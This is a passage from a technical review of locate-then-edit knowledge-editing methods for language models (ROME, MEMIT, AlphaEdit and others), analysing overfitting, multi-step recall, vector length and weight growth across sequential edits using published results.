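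Some of the failures in context may come from the weight update rather than the target vector. When Park, Kim and Jo tested their method SUIT on CHED, MEMIT averaged 74.5% over the six kinds of context, AlphaEdit 91.0% and SUIT 93.7%. Sentences naming the old object hurt MEMIT barely more than the other kinds of context did, so their setup or scoring must have differed from the original CHED evaluation. AlphaEdit finds its target vectors in much the same way as MEMIT and mainly changes the weight update used to produce them. Its lead of 16.5 points therefore suggests that the update causes much of MEMIT's weakness here.

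### Producing a name and looking something up

To answer "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?", the model has to find the founder and then his university, so producing "Steve Jobs" is not enough. If it answers without writing out the intermediate step, it has to do both while it processes the prompt.

The search requires much less. The score of each possible next word $w$ depends on the final hidden state at the last token, $h$, through

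$$\text{score}(w)=u_w^{T}h$$

where $u_w$ is a fixed vector for that word. The loss falls whenever the edit increases $u_w^Th$ for "Steve", regardless of how or at which layer this happens.

To retrieve the university, an MLP block has to receive a hidden state that produces a suitable key, which should resemble the key the block computes when an ordinary text is about Steve Jobs. A state can point strongly along $u_w$ for "Steve" without producing such a key. A state that represents Steve Jobs only in the last few layers also comes too late, because the layers that could retrieve his university have already run.

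The search can therefore end with a vector that makes the model output the name but doesn't help it retrieve other facts about him. ROME's vectors can't all be like this, since the correct answers to EVOKE's multi-step questions also became more probable after editing, averaged over many edits. That average doesn't show how often the lookup works.

### Which layers serve the second step

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) traced this process in unedited GPT-J, which has 28 layers, using two-step questions that the model could already answer. One example asks for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship, so the model has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid.

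The *logit lens* converts an intermediate hidden state into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. When it was applied to the last token, the intermediate answer (Spain) peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer (Madrid) in layers 21 to 24. When the question named Spain directly, there was no such earlier peak for Spain.

Researchers tested whether the model uses the intermediate answer by changing the hidden state at the last token so that the logit lens no longer showed "Spain". In layers 17 to 19, this lowered the probability of the correct final answer, while removing an unrelated word had no clear effect. A similar test on MLP blocks pointed to layers 17 to 21, but it is less direct because it measures the answer's probability in one block's output, not in the model's final prediction.

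The second fact therefore seems to come from MLP blocks in deeper layers at the last token, while MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and targets the last token of the subject. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested what this means for edits with PMET, a variant of MEMIT that uses only the MLP part of its optimized states to update the weights. The edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, and it can matter at either step:

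| Position of the edited fact | Example | Unedited model, old answer | PMET, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | The mayor of the capital city of Spain | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| Second step | The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located | 41.7% | 2.9% |

The near-total failure at the second step is weak evidence about the target value vector. The prompt about Barcelona never mentions Spain, so it has no last subject token at which the early layers could compute $k_*$ and add the vector. The edit therefore doesn't take effect, and a better search for the vector at the same site couldn't change that.

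At the first step, by contrast, the prompt names Spain, so the edit can take effect. The 64.3% score suggests that the later layers can often look up a further fact from the vector. However, it is higher than the unedited model's score on the old facts, so the new questions may be easier. These results come from roughly 300 two-step questions for each position. On MQuAKE-3K, a dataset of 3,000 questions with two to four steps and often several edits, PMET scored only 12.1% when the edits came at the beginning of the chain.

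### Editing the deeper layers as well

The IFMET method edits the model in two rounds. The first applies ordinary PMET to layers 3 to 8 with the usual edit prompt. The second searches for a new vector using a two-step prompt, such as the one about Barcelona, places it at the last token of that prompt, and edits layers 16 to 20. The extra fact, that Barcelona is in Spain, comes from Wikidata or from the model itself.

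On MQuAKE-3K, IFMET raised accuracy from 6.5% to 33.4% when the edited facts came at the end of the chain and from 12.1% to 20.2% when they came at the beginning. For edits in the middle, accuracy stayed about the same (16.1% and 15.3%). When the prompt also encouraged step-by-step reasoning, the overall average rose from 17.0% with PMET to 31.0% with IFMET.

Removing one part of the method at a time on a smaller set showed that the parts depend on each other:

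| Version | Multi-step accuracy | Success on the edit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| IFMET | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary edit prompt in the deeper layers | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| Two-step prompt in the early layers | 15.1% | 99.6% |
| Second round only | 23.1% | 66.6% |

Editing deeper layers helps little without a two-step prompt, and adding one doesn't help when editing early layers. This fits the idea that the model recalls the same fact in a different place when it has to infer the subject.

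IFMET installs the new fact a second time, for prompts that only imply the subject. This does not make the original vector a better basis for lookups. The second search also optimizes for the new answer at the end of particular prompts, so it could overfit to them in the same way. Its prompts use relations from MQuAKE, so some of the gain may come from their similarity to the test questions.

### The same questions in a chat

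In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported much better results without changing the editing methods. They gave edited models EVOKE's multi-step questions as user messages in an ordinary chat, with no instruction to reason step by step. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded each reply from 0 to 5 for what they call factuality, meaning whether the reply reasons from the new fact. They then rescaled the grades to 0 to 100.

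| Factuality (0–100) | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The unedited models score low because the rubric gives 0 to any answer based on the old fact, not because they can't answer such questions. Their scores still show that any points the edited models score above this baseline come from the edits. The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models show that the chat format alone is not enough either.

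For ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of the replies received full marks, 24.2% received 0, and the rest received partial marks. Ye and colleagues interpret this as nearly all-or-nothing, with the model either completing the whole chain from the new fact or not using the fact at all. Some replies are less clear-cut. One MEMIT reply that scored 3 gave the correct first step but then strayed from the correct reasoning. Another reply, which scored 0, first stated the new fact, then withdrew it and answered from the old one, similar to the relapses in CHED.

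The ROME-edited model stated the first answer and then the second in 81.3% of its correct replies. The unedited model did the same in 75% of its correct replies, so the edit didn't introduce this pattern.

### Why writing out the first answer helps

Suppose the model begins its reply with "The founder of Microsoft is Steve Jobs". This wording is close to the edit prompt, and the search optimized the vector to produce exactly that name. Once the name is in the text, the early layers compute the ordinary key for Steve Jobs at "Jobs", and the model can recall Reed College with knowledge it had before the edit. The vector at "Microsoft" only has to produce the name, and all the layers are available again for the second step.

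If $b$ stands for the first answer the model writes, the probability of the final answer $a$ to a question $q$ is

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_b P(b\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,b)$$

For example, if a model writes "Steve Jobs" in 80% of its replies and then gives the right university in 80% of those, it reaches the right answer this way in 64% of its replies. The later layers don't have to carry out both steps at once.

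Writing out the steps should also help when the edited fact comes second. If the model first writes that Barcelona is in Spain, the edited fact's subject, Spain, appears in the text and the early layers can compute its key. The evidence for this is weak. When Zhang, Li and colleagues prompted PMET-edited GPT-J to reason step by step, its accuracy on these questions rose only from 6.5% to 11.9%. But GPT-J is an old model that gains little from such prompts even before editing, and EVOKE's examples place the edited fact first, so there is no comparable test of the newer models.

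The explanation fits the replies, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because Ye and colleagues changed the prompt format, let the model write freely and graded the replies instead of comparing probabilities, all at once. They also classified only the correct replies. If 81% of the wrong replies also stated their steps, stating the steps would not distinguish success from failure. Asking the same model in the same chat to reply with only the final answer would be a better test.

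### How far the chat results go

The factuality rubric gives credit for reasoning from the new fact and doesn't compare the answer with a reference, so a score of 65.8 does not mean that 65.8% of the answers were correct. In one published example, the edit makes German the official language of "English plural", and the question is which language family that language belongs to. The model correctly answers that German is West Germanic, but English is too, so the final answer alone couldn't show that the model used the edit.

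Human raters graded 100 of the outputs with the same rubric. Their average factuality grade was 3.17, the model judge's was 3.21, and the two sets of grades correlated at 0.88. This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric much as people do. The comparison doesn't test the rubric itself, and 100 outputs are too few to check the judge separately for each model and editing method.

Ye and colleagues also conclude that the effect grows with the model's general ability, because the scores rise from the top of the table to the bottom. But the four models come from three families, and many other differences between them could produce that order. The order of ability is also doubtful. In tests by Park, Choi and colleagues, an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat Mistral-7B-Instruct on four of five general benchmarks, including MMLU (66.9% to 60.8%). The exact versions may differ, but if Llama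 is the stronger model, the scores do not rise steadily with ability.

An edited model can succeed in a chat even when the vector is severely overfitted. ROME's same-subject overfit rate on Qwen1.5-0.5B was 96.3%, yet the model scored 49.6 for factuality. A vector that promotes "Steve Jobs" after any mention of Microsoft is well suited to supplying the first step in answering a question about Microsoft's founder, and the model can use its ordinary knowledge of Steve Jobs for the remaining steps.

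Such a vector would fail on a multi-step question that starts from another relation, such as "What is the population of the city where Microsoft has its headquarters?" Writing out the first step would put the wrong answer into the text. Some published replies contain a milder error of this kind. After an edit changed the original language of the Spanish play *Mariana Pineda* to Tamil, the model correctly listed places where Tamil is an official language but called the work a Tamil epic poem.

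Writing out steps also doesn't obviously help with "When was Microsoft founded?", because that question has no intermediate answer to write down. However, ROME's high overfit rate on such questions was measured in plain text completion and could be lower in a chat.

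## The length, confidence and direction of optimized vectors

Many vectors fit the same edit, so the one that optimization returns depends partly on settings unrelated to the fact, such as the learning rate. Researchers have compared the optimized vectors by length, by how confident they make the model in the new answer and, much less often, by direction.

"Length" can refer to the length of the shift $\delta$ or of the optimized vector $v_0+\delta$, which the later layers receive. The length of $\delta$ is the distance between the optimized vector and the original vector $v_0$. A long shift can leave the vector's own length unchanged if it changes only the vector's direction.

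### States several times too long

Ye and colleagues compared MEMIT's target hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B with the unedited model's states for the same subjects, using the 1,031 edits in EVOKE's main split. They ran the search with its usual learning rate of 0.5 and clamp of 4, then without the clamp, and then with a learning rate of 0.01 and up to 100 steps instead of 25. The target states were extremely long without the clamp, and shorter but still clearly outside the natural range with it. At the lower learning rate, they were about as long as the unedited model's states.

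In ROME's code, the clamp rescales only the shift, not the hidden state itself as Ye and colleagues describe. This explains why clamping doesn't bring the states back to normal. By the triangle inequality, a shift at the limit, with $\lVert\delta\rVert = 4\lVert v_0\rVert$, produces a state at least three times as long as the original. If the shift is perpendicular to the original state, the factor is $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.1.

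The search probably reaches this limit almost immediately. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so with a learning rate of 0.5, Adam's first update has a length of about $0.5\times\sqrt{4096}=32$. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average length of about 5.3 for finished targets in the closely related Llama-3-8B. If the unedited states have at most that length, the clamp allows a shift of at most about 21, which the first update exceeds. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first update has a length of only 0.64.

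GPT-J's hidden states also have 4,096 coordinates, but its finished targets averaged 63 in length. The same first update is therefore half as long as a finished target in GPT-J and six times as long as one in Llama-3. This suggests a learning rate that suited the models in the early experiments can be far too high for a newer one. According to Ye and colleagues, PMET, AlphaEdit and most other methods of this type kept the high rate because the loss still converged and the edits were fast.

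### What the lower learning rate changed

Ye and colleagues then compared the low-rate version with MEMIT-LTI, a variant of MEMIT that adds constraints to the search to reduce overfitting. They report that lowering the learning rate worked better on every measure they show (efficacy and EVOKE's four overfit tests). They conclude that an engineering setting can matter more than a carefully designed constraint.

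The comparison has several gaps:

- It leaves out the paraphrase score. Attention penalties reduced overfitting partly at the expense of paraphrases, and a lower learning rate could do the same.
- MEMIT-LTI kept the learning rate of 0.5. Its constraints might still help at the lower rate, so the result doesn't show that they are useless.
- The experiment covers one model, one random seed and one alternative learning rate.
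- The learning rate and the step limit changed together.

The last gap matters less for length than for overfitting. Adam moves each coordinate by roughly the learning rate or less at every update, so 24 updates at 0.5 can move it by about 12, while 99 updates at 0.01 can move it by about 1. The extra steps would, if anything, make the vectors longer, so the lower rate must have shortened them. This reasoning doesn't extend to overfitting, because more steps may also lead to a better direction.

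Oversized updates may make overfitting worse in Llama, but earlier results on GPT-J suggest they may not be its main cause in general. With ROME on GPT-J, Wang and colleagues found no learning rate that worked as well as their attention penalty. In the first EVOKE results, MEMIT's same-subject overfit rate on GPT-J was 82%, even though a learning rate of 0.5 is much less extreme relative to that model's longer target vectors.

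Ye and colleagues also plotted the states with t-SNE, a method that draws points close together if they are close in the original space. The low-rate states lined up with the unedited ones, but the standard ones did not. The plot may largely repeat the result about length, because states several times too long are far from all natural states, whatever their direction.

### How sure the edited model should be

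If the search continues after the new answer is already the most likely one, the vector gets longer and the model becomes more confident. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability of edited facts with the probability that unedited models give to facts they already predict correctly. The paper tests MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET, which imposes each new association exactly, as ROME does.

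Their remedy, *most-probable early stopping*, ends the search at the first step at which the new object is the most likely next token in every context used for optimization:

$$o^*=\arg\max_w P_z\,[\,w\mid x_j+p\,]\quad\text{for every prefix } x_j$$

This rule applies to each context separately, whereas ROME's usual threshold on the average loss lets a low loss in one context offset a high loss in another. But the rule only requires the new object to be more likely than any other token, so a probability of 20% can be enough if the rest is spread over many tokens.

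The next table gives the average probabilities in per cent. In each pair, the first number is for the standard search and the second for early stopping.

| Model | Known facts, before editing | EMMET | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 39 | 98 / 47 | 65 / 14 | 98 / 39 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 92 / 59 | 75 / 41 | 84 / 37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49 | 99 / 61 | 77 / 41 | 75 / 33 |

The EMMET column probably shows the optimized vector's effect most directly, because EMMET requires the edited weights to produce that vector exactly. The standard search gives probabilities of 92% to 99% in that column, and early stopping brings them within about 12 percentage points of the probabilities for known facts.

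MEMIT's weight update produces only part of the requested change, which may explain why early stopping leaves its edits on GPT-2 XL at 14%, compared with 39% for known facts. A vector that is only just strong enough during the search is too weak once some of it is lost. Some of the usual overconfidence may therefore compensate for that loss, even if it wasn't designed to.

Early stopping also reduced the time per edit by 39% to 76%. On Llama-3-8B, an EMMET edit took 1.9 seconds instead of 7.7.

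Gupta and colleagues then made 10,000 edits in batches of 100 and tested all of them at the end. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B in per cent. Its last column is the share of questions about other subjects on which the model still ranks the original answer above the new one.

| Method | Efficacy: standard / early stopping | Paraphrase: standard / early stopping | Other subjects: standard / early stopping |
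|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 / 65.8 | 49.3 / 57.6 | 51.3 / 50.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 / 88.4 | 63.4 / 82.1 | 52.9 / 56.5 |
| EMMET | 85.0 / 93.0 | 75.1 / 86.1 | 49.1 / 55.7 |

All three scores compare two candidate answers, so a model that can no longer tell them apart scores about 50%. Standard MEMIT was already at that level, so MEMIT's small decline on other subjects is meaningless. Every other score in the table improved with early stopping, as did every score of this kind on Llama-2-7B. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also kept their performance on six general language tasks for longer with early stopping, while EMMET's performance was about the same.

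Gupta and colleagues call the high probabilities a clear case of overfitting, since the models choose among tens of thousands of tokens. This is a third sense of the word, because a model can assign 99% probability to Microsoft as the company Steve Jobs founded and still give a year when asked for one. The experiment didn't include other questions about the edited subjects. It's also unclear that edited facts should match the 49% average for known facts, because that average combines facts the model knows well with facts it barely knows, and many of the sentences could correctly continue with a different word.

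In the linear example, early stopping would end the search just beyond a shift of (4, 0, 0), where "Steve Jobs" passes 50% on the edit prompt. Compared with the shift (8, 0, 0), this would lower the probability of "Steve Jobs" from 60% to 6% on the question about the year, but also from 50% to 12% on the paraphrase. Early stopping reduces overfitting in this example by weakening a badly directed edit. The higher paraphrase scores after 10,000 real edits don't rule this out, because they also reflect reduced damage between edits. Testing single edits on paraphrases and same-subject questions would show the tradeoff more clearly.

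### How repeated edits make vectors longer

The edited matrices also grow over many edits. A matrix's length (its Frobenius norm) is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Gupta and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the edited matrices were more than ten times their original length with MEMIT and twice with AlphaEdit. A longer matrix produces longer outputs on average, which make up a larger share of the hidden state and so can override what other layers contribute. This helps the edits succeed but damages abilities that depend on the other layers.

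Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain the growth as a feedback loop between the length of the weights and the length of the value vectors. Suppose that edit number $n$ changes the output for a key $k$ from $v_{\text{old}}=W_{n-1}k$ to $v_{\text{new}}$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, working out the squared length of the weights after ROME's rank-one update gives an exact recurrence:

$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2=\lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2+\frac{\lVert v_{\text{new}}\rVert^2-\lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

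For any other $C$, the same recurrence holds for suitably rescaled weights and keys.

The shift doesn't appear in this recurrence, so the weights grow only if the finished vectors are longer than the ones they replace. For a key of length 2, replacing a value of length 3 with one of length 5 adds $(25-9)/4=4$ to the squared length of the weights. Replacing the original value with another of length 3 adds nothing, even if the new value points in the opposite direction and the shift has length 6.

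The loop arises because longer weights produce longer values, and the next search starts from these. At several points in a series of edits, Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured the average squared length of the old and new values. Both rose roughly in proportion to the squared length of the weights, apart from a constant, but the new values rose faster. If $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ are the two slopes and $K$ is the typical value of $1/\lVert k\rVert^2$, each edit multiplies the squared length of the weights by about

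$$R=1+K\,(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})$$

Because $R$ is greater than 1, the growth is exponential. If $R$ were 1.002, for example, the weights would be 2.7 times as long after 1,000 edits and 7.4 times as long after 2,000. During MEMIT edits to Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the weights' length did rise almost linearly.

The clamp can't stop this growth, because its limit is a multiple of the current vector's length, which grows with the weights. With a multiple of 4, the new value vector can be five times as long as the old one, so the squared length can rise 25-fold at every edit.

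### Giving every target the same length

*Norm-Anchor Scaling* breaks the loop by giving every finished vector the same length, $\tau$, before the weight update:

$$v_{\text{new}}\leftarrow\frac{\tau}{\lVert v_{\text{new}}\rVert}\,v_{\text{new}}$$

This keeps the vector's direction. Liu, Zhu and colleagues set $\tau$ by running the search for 1,000 facts on the unedited model and taking the root mean square of the lengths of the resulting vectors. The new values then can no longer grow with the weights, so $s_{\text{new}}$ is zero and the multiplier becomes $1-Ks_{\text{old}}$. In their measurements this multiplier was between 0 and 1, so the weights settle at a finite length.

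Facts were edited one at a time, and a method counted as collapsed when the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase success and accuracy on other subjects fell to 60 or below. On Llama-3-8B, the fixed length postponed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit collapsed after 4,000 edits without the fixed length, but did not collapse in 20,877 CounterFact edits with it. After the last edit, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 98.0% with the fixed length and 66.3% without it, and its paraphrase success was 82.7% with it and 58.8% without it.

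Even with the fixed length, the edits damaged the model's answers about other subjects. The unedited model preferred the original answer on 89.8% of questions about these subjects. After all the edits, this fell to 60.4% with the fixed length and 50.0% without it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed length also slightly lowered AlphaEdit's paraphrase success, from 58.4% to 55.1%.

The exact value of $\tau$ hardly mattered. Liu, Zhu and colleagues deliberately skewed their estimate of it by using only the facts with the shortest or longest vectors, which gave values from 4.6 to 6.0. After 4,000 edits, the overall score varied by less than one point across these values. The order of the edits mattered more. When the edits with the longest vectors came first, MEMIT's score after 1,000 edits was 68.6 even with the fixed length, compared with 80.3 in the default order.

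However, $\tau$ is the typical length of the vectors the search produces, not of natural subject states. Norm-Anchor Scaling prevents lengths from growing across edits, but if the search already makes vectors too long on an unedited model, the scaling keeps them too long.

The single-edit results are consistent with this. On 1,000 separate edits to Llama-3-8B, fixing the vector length left MEMIT's efficacy at 98.2%, raised its paraphrase success from 80.3% to 82.1% and barely changed its score on other subjects. Even in the quarter of edits whose vectors shrank most, paraphrase success fell only from 90.8% to 88.0%.

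This is a weak test of how length affects overfitting, because the lengths didn't vary much. In the experiment with misestimated values, the longest quarter of the vectors had a typical length of 5.8, so scaling them to the default of 5.3 would shorten them by only about 8%. The lower learning rate presumably had a far larger effect on length. The tests also didn't include other questions about the edited subject.

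On MQuAKE's multi-step questions, the fixed length improved AlphaEdit's accuracy only slightly after 100 edits, from 16.2% to 16.7%. After 3,000 edits, accuracy had dropped to almost zero with AlphaEdit alone but was 17.5% with the fixed length.

### Exponential or linear growth?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, analyse the same growth and reach an apparently different result. They derive upper limits on it for three kinds of editing. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, as in MEMIT, the weights grow at most linearly with the number of edits $t$. If each update also protects the keys of earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit, the added length is at most proportional to $1+\ln t$. If sequential editing gives the same result as making all the edits in one batch, the limit doesn't depend on $t$.

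Their first limit follows from the size of a single update. If the shift requested at each edit has a length of at most $C_r$, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that summarizes the old keys, one edit can add at most

$$\frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

to the length of the weights, so $t$ edits can add at most $t$ times that much. When each update protects earlier keys, the matrix it has to invert grows with $t$. The contribution of each edit then shrinks roughly like $1/t$, and the sum of these contributions grows like a logarithm.

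All three limits assume that the same $C_r$ holds for every edit, while the feedback explanation depends on longer weights leading to longer targets. If the largest possible shift is instead some multiple $c$ of the current length of the weights, the same reasoning gives

$$\lVert W_t\rVert\le\Big(1+\frac{c}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\Big)\lVert W_{t-1}\rVert$$

which allows exponential growth. The paper concedes this point when it notes that the limits on keys and shifts can scale with the weights, so an explosion near collapse doesn't contradict the theorem. The two analyses are therefore compatible, and the feedback explanation still stands.

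The paper's own method removes the feedback by computing each new key and shift on the original model, so earlier edits can't affect the targets. It updates the weights to match the result of a single batch edit. This match is guaranteed only when the method edits one layer or treats the layers independently, and standard MEMIT does neither. In Qwen3-8B, the weight length of the earliest edited layer was 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 212 after 10,000, and the weight lengths of the other four edited layers grew less. The share of edit prompts with the new object as the most likely answer fell from 98.8% to 91.3%.

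That result doesn't show which of the two changes matters more. Using MEMIT's ordinary update with every target computed on the original model would help separate their effects. Some evidence already suggests that length is only part of the problem. MEMIT with a fixed target length still collapsed after 1,500 edits, while AlphaEdit, which protects earlier edits, did not collapse with the same fix.

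Controlling weight growth also doesn't ensure that an edit generalizes. After the paper's method had made its first 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the weights had grown little, but the model produced the new object on only 54.4% of paraphrases under the stricter criterion that it be the most likely answer.

### Directions that edits share

There is much less evidence about direction. The forum study *Gender Vectors in ROME's Latent Space* found that a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates with a threshold, perfectly separated vectors that ROME had optimized for GPT-J by gender. If the classifier also works on new edits, the vectors share a direction related to gender, even though ROME optimized each one separately.

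A shared direction would support the view that the search uses features the later layers already respond to, rather than finding an arbitrary pattern for each edit. It would also suggest one way an edit could affect other outputs. For example, if the new answer is associated with men, the search might move the subject's representation along a general gender direction, which could change the pronouns the model later uses for that subject.

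But GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear classifier can perfectly separate up to 4,097 of them under any labelling, even a random one, unless the vectors lie in a special arrangement. A perfect score is informative only for vectors the classifier was not fitted to, or for a much larger set. Even then, it shows only that the vectors contain information about gender, which the later layers may not use. To test whether they do, one could add the direction to a subject's hidden state and check whether the model's pronouns change.

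### Short and natural are different properties

In Llama-3.1-8B, shorter vectors overfitted less, but in the linear example the shortest shift overfits. The two results are compatible because a search can get the distance or the direction wrong. In the example, shortening the overfitted shift from 12 to 8 reduces the overfitting but doesn't remove it. The shift that gets all three prompts right is longer than either, so a stronger preference for short shifts would move the search away from it.

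The lower learning rate may have improved the direction as well as the length. If the gradient's coordinates followed a normal distribution, Adam's first update would make an angle of about 37° with the gradient, and about 36% of the update's squared length would be perpendicular to the gradient. This single update may be longer than the natural state at a rate of 0.5, but it is small at 0.01, so later updates have more opportunity to correct it.

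Rescaling the vectors could separate the effect of length from that of direction. One test would shorten the standard vectors to the length of the low-rate ones without changing their direction, and another would lengthen the low-rate vectors to match the standard ones. If the shortened vectors overfitted as little as the low-rate ones, the benefit would come from length; otherwise, direction would have to be part of the explanation. The edit would also have to succeed after rescaling, because a vector that is too weak shows little overfitting anyway.

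A vector of natural length may still be unlike any state the model normally produces, because almost all directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are far from such states. Ye and colleagues compared the optimized states with the unedited states of the same subjects. That comparison can show whether a state looks normal for Microsoft, but not whether it looks like the state of a company that Steve Jobs founded.

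Steve Jobs did found NeXT, for example. If the model has learned this, the hidden state at "NeXT" leads to "Steve Jobs" after "was founded by" and to a year after "was founded in the year". The state's effect therefore already depends on the relation in the prompt, which the loss doesn't require. Copying the whole state to "Microsoft" would be a bad edit, because it would also copy NeXT's founding year and everything else the model has learned about NeXT.

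Averaging over many subjects would remove most of these individual details. For a relation such as mother tongue, researchers could average the model's hidden states for native English speakers and subtract the average for native French speakers. They could then measure the angle between this difference and the shifts that the search finds for edits from French to English. None of the studies of length or confidence makes this comparison. If edits with smaller angles also had lower same-subject overfit rates, that would be good evidence that natural directions matter.

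## Remedies that change what the vector is optimized for

The ordinary search optimizes the vector almost entirely to make the new object highly probable after the edit prompt. Researchers have tried adding other texts to the loss, optimizing the vector to imitate an example of correct behaviour, specifying the route by which the answer reaches the last token, and restricting the values the vector can take. SADR's attention penalty and CoRE's penalty on variation across contexts also change the loss, while a lower learning rate and early stopping change only where the search ends.

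The same-subject test is called "Subject Specificity" in EVOKE but "Relation Specificity" in CounterFact_RS and RippleEdits. In the SUIT experiments, plain "Specificity" means the same-relation test.

### More examples

The usual remedy for overfitting is more training data. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds with MEMIT, using GPT-4o to write ten paraphrases of each edited fact and ten other facts about its subject. MEMIT normally optimizes the vector on the edit prompt and five copies of it with random prefixes. One variant replaced those copies with five prefixed paraphrases, such as "Microsoft was established by". The other added five facts, such as "Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond", to the loss.

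The paraphrases made MEMIT worse on every task except the paraphrase test, but the other facts improved its scores on all four overfit tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrases teach the model to give the new object however the sentence is worded, while other facts prevent it from learning only one pattern for the subject.

In the linear example with three prompts, the overfitted shift (8, 0, 0) gave "Steve Jobs" log-odds of +4 on the edit prompt, 0 on the paraphrase and +0.4 on the question about the founding year. If the loss also requires +4 on the paraphrase, the shortest shift becomes (8, 4.62, 0). The log-odds on the question about the year are still +0.4, because its unit vector, (0.8, 0, 0.6), has no component along the second axis.

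With a slightly different unit vector, (0.8, 0.36, 0.48), the extra component would raise the log-odds on that question from +0.4 to about +2.1, which raises the probability from 60% to about 89%. Something similar probably happens in real models. A direction that promotes "Steve Jobs" under many wordings is likely to promote it under other relations too, because all these prompts share the subject.

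If the loss includes the question about the year instead, it protects that answer but leaves the paraphrase at 50%, as a well-placed KL term would. Only a loss that includes both kinds of example leads to the shift that gets all three prompts right. Zhang and colleagues tested the two kinds separately, so their experiment doesn't show whether the combination works as well in a real model.

The improvement on the same-subject test is the least surprising, because the additional facts have the same form as that test's questions. The improvements on multi-step questions, prefix distraction and the same-relation test are better evidence that the vector itself improved.

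Using extra facts also requires somebody to find true statements about each subject, which is difficult for obscure ones, and to leave out any that the edit should change. An outdated statement would make the search preserve an error.

Editing many facts at once doesn't supply such examples. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of facts that MEMIT edits together, overfitting hardly changed. They point out that each fact still has very few examples of its own. MEMIT also optimizes each target vector separately, so the loss for one fact doesn't include the other facts in the batch.

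### A model to imitate

An unedited model can use a new fact if the prompt contains it. On Llama-2-7B, supplying the fact this way preserved the subject's other relations much better than a ROME edit did. Zhang and colleagues propose *Learn the Inference* (LTI), which uses this behaviour as a target. LTI runs the unedited model on the edit prompt with the sentence $c$ = "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" in front. It then searches for a vector that makes the model behave the same way without that sentence.

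LTI's loss has three parts. The *subject representation constraint* compares the hidden states at the last token of the subject, in a layer $m$ above the edited one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SRC}=D_{KL}\big(P_z[h_s^{m}\mid p]\;\big\|\;P[h_s^{m}\mid c+p]\big)$$

As before, $P_z$ is the model with the trial vector in place, $P$ is the unedited model and $p$ is the edit prompt. The layer $m$ is 15 in GPT-J and Llama-2-7B and 30 in GPT-2 XL. Earlier interpretability work found that attention carries information from the subject to the last token at these layers. KL divergence compares probability distributions, so the hidden states must first be converted into distributions, but the formula omits this step.

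The *output distribution constraint* does the same for the next-word probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ODC}=D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot\mid p]\;\big\|\;P[\,\cdot\mid c+p]\big)$$

The *new knowledge constraint*, $\mathcal{L}_N$, is the first term of ROME's loss, and the search minimizes a weighted sum of all three:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{SRC}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{ODC}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{N}$$

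The table gives the EVOKE results in per cent. Each cell shows the result for the original method before the slash and for the version with LTI after it.

| Model and method | Same-subject score | Multi-step: probability of new object | Multi-step: probability of correct answer | Paraphrase success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 21.8 / 30.8 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 11.8 / 11.0 | 96.3 / 92.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 26.0 / 38.2 | 16.8 / 8.1 | 11.9 / 11.4 | 92.7 / 90.2 |
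| GPT-J, ROME | 6.8 / 28.4 | 41.0 / 11.1 | 18.0 / 17.2 | 99.3 / 96.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 17.7 / 29.9 | 25.8 / 16.4 | 18.5 / 17.0 | 95.2 / 91.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 45.6 / 57.4 | 21.7 / 15.6 | 25.0 / 23.5 | 93.6 / 89.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 23.4 / 47.6 | 30.5 / 14.2 | 22.3 / 21.3 | 96.8 / 91.7 |

LTI reduces overfitting in every case, and paraphrase success falls by only three to five points. But the unedited models have same-subject scores between 80% and 97%, so LTI recovers between a seventh and a third of the score lost to editing. SADR recovers a similar share, although the two experiments used different questions.

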